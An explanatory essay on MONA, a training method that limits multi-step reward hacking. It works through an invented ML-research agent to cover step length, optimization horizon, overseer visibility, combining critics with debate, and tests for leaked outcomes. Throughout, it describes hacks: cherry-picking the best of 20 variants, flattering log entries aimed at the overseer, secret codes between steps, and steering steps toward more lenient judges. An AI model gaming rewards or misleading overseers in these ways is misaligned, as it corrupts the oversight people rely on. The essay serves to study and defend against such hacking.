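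The example here is an agent that plans and runs machine-learning experiments. Its task is to find changes to a training method that lower an image classifier's error on new data. All the numbers about this agent are invented.

Heath lists automated science among the fields where multi-step reward hacks are likely, and compares them to p-hacking, where a researcher collects data selectively, stops when the result looks good, or rewrites the hypothesis to fit. Suppose an agent earns outcome reward for any statistically significant improvement and tries 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Planning 20 variants and later reporting only the best one is a multi-step reward hack, though either step can look like ordinary diligence on its own.

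### How large a step to score

The step should be the largest unit that the overseer can judge reliably and whose worst effect is tolerable. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending where the agent gets a reward or a response it could react to. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request, but a designer can group several into a larger step. If 100 actions share one score, training credits all of them with it, so MONA gives no protection against a trick that the agent sets up at action 5 and exploits at action 90.

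The worst an agent can do in one step depends on its permissions as well as the step's length. Farquhar and colleagues mention stopping a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files, but warn that listing every dangerous action is hard in an open-ended setting. The research agent works on an isolated machine with no internet connection. It can use at most eight GPU-hours per step, and it can't delete data or read the final test set. The worst it can do in an hour is probably to waste computing time.

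The designer plants known flaws in steps of different lengths to find out how much work the overseer can judge. Suppose the overseer catches 92% of the flaws when a step is half an hour of the agent's work, 88% when it is an hour and 65% when it is four hours. If the designer requires 85%, the step is an hour. Better oversight could allow longer steps. Lindner told Filan that he expects arguments about what the agent could do to show that steps are safe up to some length, and only tests of the overseer to suggest that longer steps are safe. The safe length will probably shrink as agents become more capable, and Farquhar and colleagues say it may become a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents.

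A step ends when the research agent launches an experiment, and the result arrives at the start of the next step. Otherwise the agent could launch the experiment, read the result and write it up within one step, and the overseer would be scoring a finished outcome. A small project might have four steps: the plan, the code and launch, the analysis, and the report.

### How far ahead to optimize

MONA and ordinary training are the two ends of a range. In between, training can count the rewards of the next $M$ steps and use approval for everything after them. If we number the steps so that $M=1$ gives MONA, the agent learns to choose

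$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a_i}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_I(s_j,a_j)+r_A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Bigr]$$

(The paper's formula uses a slightly different step count.) Unlike discounting alone, this gives almost full weight to rewards inside the horizon and no direct weight to those beyond it.

Rewards outside a step's training window can still affect it indirectly. With $M=2$, the first step trains on the rewards of steps one and two, and the second on those of steps two and three. The third reward therefore shapes what the agent does at step two, which changes the return for step one. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects of this coupling are hard to predict, but probably more benign than those of optimizing the whole task. The guarantee about control incentives also weakens, because once a step earns credit for the next step's approval, the agent gains by influencing the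 overseer in between, for example by writing a glowing account of its progress in the log.

A builder should check how the code adds up approval when $M$ is greater than 1. The formula counts it once, at the end of the horizon, but the description of the Camera Dropbox code adds it to every step's reward before optimizing, and Heath's formula also sums it over the horizon. The difference matters if approval estimates future reward. Suppose an agent can deliver a box now for 1 point, which ends the episode, or wait and get an approval of 0.95 because delivery is still to come. If approval is added at every step, waiting twice and then delivering earns 2.9 points over three steps, so the agent is rewarded for waiting. Counting approval only once removes that reward.

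In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon led to more reward hacking but often improved performance, especially when the approval was noisy. Lindner described the result to Filan as a window of horizons long enough for the agent to be competent but too short for it to hack the reward. Noise narrows this window by raising the lower limit while leaving the upper one about the same. He still recalled a workable range of something like five to 15 steps with noisy approval.

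The upper limit on the horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. The team also built a version with four semi-translucent boxes, in which the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent hacked. But a designer usually doesn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess. The research agent's hack can take as few as two steps, a plan and a report, so its designer should use $M=1$.

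A longer horizon doesn't always earn more, either. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with two paths of three steps each. Lindner recalled the rewards as follows:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the lower path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again. The one-step agent was lucky, because the better path happened to have the higher first reward. A short-sighted agent could also carry out the first half of a long hack by chance, if that half earns a high reward by itself.

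For this reason, the team could not prove that shorter horizons rule out any class of hacks. Lindner said they found no set of assumptions they were happy with. Filan suggested assuming that each reward tends to resemble the one before it, which would make such reversals rare. Lindner liked the idea, but neither worked it out. The assumption seems a poor fit for research, where a good result can follow weeks of disappointing ones.

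With $M=1$, successive steps can also work against each other. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues compared them to generations in an economic model, each of which pursues its own interests and may undo the last one's work or limit what the next can do. A co-author agreed this could happen if the overseer were bad enough. The research agent might drop a half-finished experiment every hour because a new idea always looks slightly better. Its overseer should therefore see the approved plan at every later step and ask for a reason when the agent departs from it.

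### What the overseer may see

The research agent's overseer reads the task, background papers, the log of earlier steps, and the proposed step with the agent's reasons for it. The overseer then rates the step by answering this question: "If the agent carries on as in the attached examples, how much will this step help us learn whether the change lowers error on new data?" A careful experiment that will probably find no effect can score well, though it would score badly if the overseer rated steps by how much improvement they expected.

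The log includes the results of earlier experiments because nobody could judge the next one without them. With $M=1$, including a result doesn't affect the reward for the plan that produced it, as long as scores are final. The overseer scores the plan before its result appears, and the overseer's reaction to the result affects only the score of the analysis. If the overseer could revise the plan's score afterwards, the result would become part of the plan's reward.

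A rater who keeps seeing plans with 20 variants lead to impressive reports may start to favour such plans in other projects. One group of people should therefore score plans and another should score analyses. A frozen model doesn't have this problem if it keeps no memory between projects.

The designer also hides some things from every overseer: the result of the run that the step launches, the scores of similar plans in other projects, and the formula for the final measured score. In many tasks the overseer can safely see the state right after the action, but here that state may contain the result, so the overseer learns only whether the job started without an error.

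The report needs special care because it is the last step. If its immediate reward were the size of the reported improvement, the agent could earn it by choosing the most flattering of its 20 results, which is a single-step reward hack. The designer therefore sets the immediate reward to zero and has the overseer judge whether each claim matches the logs. According to Heath, approval based on statistical significance brings back the pressure that produces false discoveries, while approval based only on following a registered plan may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything. A designer can reduce the second problem by letting the agent propose follow-up experiments freely, as long as the report labels them as exploratory.

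### Choosing a source

Evidence about the four sources comes from very different tasks, so the table can't rank them on one scale.

| Source | Foresight shown so far | How outcome information gets in | Main way of being gamed | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Good on small maps; no better than chance at picking the more successful of two research ideas | Seeing later states; hearing which steps scored well | Flattery and persuasive explanations | Minutes or hours of skilled work per step | Setting the standard, auditing, supplying labels |
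| Learned estimates | Near-perfect results in a toy grid with exact values; little learning with classifiers in short runs | Outcome labels; refitting to the agent's own episodes | Steps that the model overrates | Low per step once labels exist | Scoring many steps, with forecasts as labels |
| AI critics | 52–61% right on pairs of research ideas untuned, 77% after tuning on recorded results | Prompts about the score; tuning on results; weights shared with the agent | Length, and text that only looks thorough | One or a few model calls per step | A first judgement of every step |
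| Debate | Helps some judges reject wrong answers; untested on forecasts about an agent's steps | Debaters who report or predict the measured score; judges trained on results | Rhetoric, bluffs and collusion | Several model calls, and slower training | Disputed steps where one side can point to a flaw |

People, untuned critics and debaters cannot reliably tell which of the research agent's ideas will work, but they can probably spot a badly designed experiment. The designer should therefore ask them whether its experiments are sound, and accept that approval will teach the agent to run good experiments more than to pick good ideas. The agent can still find good ideas by testing many ideas honestly.

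A critic tuned on published results would pick winners more often but, as described earlier, it might favour ideas that merely do well in published comparisons. Such a critic is safer if it only suggests ideas to the agent and doesn't affect the approval.

### Combining sources

The cheapest workable arrangement is probably to have critics score every step, use debate to settle the steps on which they disagree, and have people check the results and supply labels. Suppose the research agent takes 20,000 steps in training. Two critics from different model families score each step, and the designer averages their scores if they are within 0.15 of each other. On the 1,600 steps where the scores differ by more, one model argues that the step has a flaw, another defends it, and a judge decides. People decide 300 of these disputed steps. They also audit 300 random steps and 200 from among the highest-scoring.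 At 20 minutes each, the 800 human judgements take about 267 hours.

The random sample estimates how often the whole arrangement fails. If people find no serious flaw in 300 steps, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 200 seriously flawed steps in 20,000. The high-scoring sample matters because training reinforces those steps most, so a rare flaw that scores highly will become more common.

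A second critic adds less protection if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites evidence that correlated errors between similar models can undermine oversight. If each critic misses 20% of flaws independently, both miss only 4%. If half of each critic's misses are flaws that neither can detect, and the rest are independent, both miss about 11%. The critics don't disagree about those steps, so the steps don't go to debate. Only the human audit can catch these flaws, and only if the auditors notice what the critics miss.

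Mixing sources also creates a new way to game the signal. If debates give scores 0.1 higher than critics on average, the agent can get higher scores by writing steps that critics disagree on, so that those steps go to debate. Before training, the designer should have both procedures score the same 100 steps and remove any constant difference between their scores, then repeat this later with steps the agent has learned to write.

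The designer can use some of the audit labels to retrain the critics, but should never let the rest affect training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. An agent trained against every available check will tend to keep the faults that all of them miss, and the designer will have no unused check left to reveal those faults.

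Another option is to search less hard within each step. Quantilization, proposed by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, replaces the best-scoring option with a random choice from the top share of options that a trusted starting model would propose. If the share is 10%, no option can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the starting model. A hack that the starting model proposes once in 1,000 steps would then appear in at most 1% of steps. If the share is 1%, the hack could appear in up to 10% of steps. Farquhar and colleagues object that the share is hard to choose, and Lindner told Filan that neither quantilization nor MONA is clearly better in theory. Lindner was interested in combining conservative optimization with foresight from another source, as quantilizing over approval would do.

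### How overseers may learn

An overseer that never learns will keep rejecting methods it doesn't understand and approving mistakes it can't see, while the agent keeps training on its approval. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes a related problem in which the value of a given set of rewards changes as agents train, so its method keeps choosing among several sets. If a MONA designer made such choices based on measured success, those results would influence the approval.

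The obvious way to teach an overseer is to train it on whether the task succeeded. The discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues includes a long dispute about doing this, centered on the proposal, mentioned earlier, that a trusted weaker model should learn from results how to use a stronger model's advice. The stronger model would earn reward only when the weaker one liked its advice.

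One objection was that the weaker model would come to accept everything. The reader who made the proposal replied that the stronger model would then get the highest score for any advice, so it would have no reason to produce clever plans that nobody understood and would produce impressive nonsense instead. Outcome reward could affect the stronger model only through the weaker model's predictions, which would also depend on the weaker model's own values.

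Another participant said that if the weaker model isn't trained, the proposal is equivalent to MONA, because the stronger model learns to answer the weaker one's questions in advance. If the weaker model is trained on success, the two models should settle on the actions that earn the most reward, with the stronger model proposing them and the weaker one carrying them out. Training the weaker model only a little would give a result somewhere between these two, with no guarantee of where. The participant felt safer with a little training than with a lot, "but not a lot safer", and would consider it if MONA didn't work well with an untrained evaluator. The reader agreed that the proposal was a backup for that case.

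The participants in this exchange argued, without experiments, that the weaker model would accept everything, that light training would preserve its values, and that it would reward only ideas it understood. The reader's answer seems right for a model that approves of everything equally, but an earlier stage of training is more dangerous. Before the weaker model accepts all advice, it learns to prefer the kinds of advice that raised the measured score, and those preferences teach the stronger model to hack.

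Small updates also add up. If each one moves the overseer's scores a tenth of the way towards the measured scores, the weight on measured scores after $n$ updates is $1-0.9^n$, which is 41% after five updates and 65% after ten. In the earlier test-writing example, trivial tests overtook thorough ones at a weight of 40%. Training the overseer only a little therefore requires a limit on the total change as well as on each update.

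Freezing the overseer during each training period is the simplest of the safer ways to update it, though the agent can then keep exploiting the overseer's mistakes until the period ends. Freezing suits short periods and tasks that the overseer already understands well.

Between periods, the designer can correct the overseer using cases that have been checked independently. For the research agent, a separate team picks 200 past steps at random and repeats the experiments on fresh data with its own code, without knowing the approval scores. The overseer then learns from the team's written explanations, which might say, for example, that a comparison failed because the two runs used different learning rates. This brings in outcome information, but from a measurement that the agent didn't produce. Random selection matters because if the team checked only the projects with the best measured scores,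 the overseer would mostly learn what a high-scoring project looks like.

The overseer can also learn from general knowledge instead of the agent's record. Human raters can take a course in experimental design, and the designer can replace a critic with a newer model trained on more recent papers. This improves the overseer's foresight without teaching it which tricks work for this agent in this environment, as long as nobody has published the agent's own reports. But a more knowledgeable critic may also be better at predicting the measured score, so it has to pass the tests below again before use.

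For the research agent, the designer should probably freeze all judges during training and update them only between periods, with general knowledge first and checked cases second, but never with measured success. An opposing debater can keep learning during training because its reward comes from the judge's verdicts, and experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest it needs to. No published experiment seems to compare the three ways of updating a judge, and much may depend on the people involved. Lindner told Filan that part of his optimism rests on people correcting their biases once someone points them out, and that it could be a problem if they don't.

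### Testing for leaked outcomes

One test for leaks keeps what the overseer sees fixed and changes what happens afterwards. The designer takes 100 of the research agent's proposed experiments and prepares one good and one bad set of results for each. The designer then runs the whole scoring process, including any shared memory, dashboards and retraining, on the same proposals twice, once for each set of results. A frozen model that reads identical text will pass easily, so the test mainly catches leaks around the model, such as a rater who hears about the results informally. If the differences between paired scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 100 proposals has a standard error of 0.01. If scores average 0.03 higher with the good results, training should stop until somebody finds the leak.

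This test can't catch an overseer that predicts the measured score without seeing any results. To catch one, the designer can vary the description of the scoring. In half the copies of a proposal, the designer writes that the final score will use validation data the agent can read, and in the other half that it will use new data. The rating question stays the same. If a plan to tune heavily on the validation data gets more approval in the first group, the overseer is predicting the measured score. However, an overseer that learned the scoring rule from past examples may ignore the description and so pass this second test too.

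The next test pairs the first step of a known hack with an innocent step of equal true value. For example, the research agent might start a hack by planning to save the model every 100 updates and check each copy against the validation set, so that it can later report the luckiest one. The innocent step would be a plan to save three copies at fixed times. The designer matches true values by choosing steps that would be equally useful if a careful researcher took over. If hack steps and innocent steps are equally likely to score higher, the hack step will score higher in at least 27 of 40 pairs only about 2% of the time, so 27 is a reasonable stopping point. The designer should also look at each type of hack separately, because an average can hide one type that scores higher every time. The test's larger weakness is that people can only build pairs from hacks they already know.

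In a related check, Farquhar and colleagues gave the loan agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. A large drop in reward means the agent's later steps do something the copy can't, possibly using a secret code between steps. But by the end of training, the drop was similar for the agent that hacked and the MONA agent that didn't, because the MONA agent had learned to make better decisions. The check is useful for choosing episodes to inspect, but it isn't enough by itself to decide whether an agent is hacking.

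### Testing for lost foresight

Approval can rise while the work gets worse. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that ordinary training on human feedback can make people more likely to approve incorrect answers, including in programming. The designer should therefore compare approval with ground truth held out from training, and do so throughout training. For the research agent, an independent team tries to reproduce a sample of its findings on data that neither the agent nor the overseer has seen.

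The sample has to be large. If about half the findings hold up, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of 13 percentage points, which would hide a serious decline. With samples of 200, the standard error is 5 points. Training stops if approval has risen since the last check and the share of findings that hold up has fallen by 10 points. Replication doesn't measure some harms, such as findings that are correct but useless. The comparison also stops being an independent test if the designer keeps choosing settings that do well on it.

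Replicating the approved work can't show whether the overseer rejected good ideas, so the team also carries out 40 of the agent's low-scored plans, including some that the overseer called confusing. If many of them turn out more useful than the plans the overseer preferred, the signal is steering the agent away from good strategies. This is a reason to improve the overseer, but not necessarily to stop training, since MONA is meant to trade some value for safety. The check misses any plans that the agent has stopped proposing because they never earned approval.

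Finally, the designer has to distinguish safety from incapacity, which was the difficulty with Heath's learned approval. A useful baseline is an agent too weak to hack, such as an early version of the research agent that can't yet finish a project. If the trained agent never hacks but completes hardly more honest projects than this baseline, its hacking rate of zero is very weak evidence that it is safe. The designer should also train a copy of the agent on outcome reward with the same budget. If that copy doesn't learn to hack, the environment was too hard or the training too short to test the approval signal.

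The designer can also start training from an agent that already hacks, as Farquhar and colleagues did in Camera Dropbox. Removing the hack took about as many training steps as learning the task from scratch, and the results were similar across all three trials. For the research agent, the designer would first train a copy to test 20 variants and report the best, then see whether approval removes the habit. Success would show that the signal discourages this hack, but not that it would discourage one nobody has thought of.

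Any confirmed hack should stop training, even if it looks minor, because reward hacking that models learn in production coding environments can generalize to broader misalignment, according to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Stopping is only useful if the designer can then fix the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that patching assumes people can recognise the bad behaviour, fix its cause without breaking the agent, replace the running system, and do all this before serious harm occurs. The research agent's isolated machine and small compute budget make the last two assumptions reasonable. MONA was designed to avoid relying on people recognising the bad behaviour, so the tests work best as extra protection for a signal that is already independent of outcomes.

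### Realistic tasks

Realistic uses of the complete method are hard to find. The core team behind MONA had already moved on to other projects when Farquhar and colleagues published their blog post, although one author said it would be great if others took it up. Heath's follow-up still used the toy grid. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that the follow-up he most wanted was a realistic demonstration. He expected this to be much easier than when the project began, because reinforcement learning for language models had improved and agents now started out doing sensible things.

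*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes several of the many systems that developers have built to score an agent's steps. ARCO, for agents with multi-step tasks, writes a rubric for each step and updates the rubrics and rewards as the agent learns. ARBOR, for search agents, keeps a store of reusable rubrics and adds their scores to the base reward, so the agent can still learn when all its attempts end equally well. The survey groups methods by the type of signal. Scoring each step doesn't by itself make training myopic, and a set-up like ARBOR's would also need a change to its base reward if that reward depends on outcomes. ARCO's changing rubrics raise the same question as any overseer that learns alongside the agent.

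These systems could still be a practical place to start. Lindner advised starting with a setting where people want to build the best possible agent, rather than designing a task specially to study approval signals. Working out the best way to use MONA there would lead them to try different kinds of approval. A team whose system already scores each step could keep the scores and the task fixed, stop passing reward back between steps, and measure how much less useful work the agent does.
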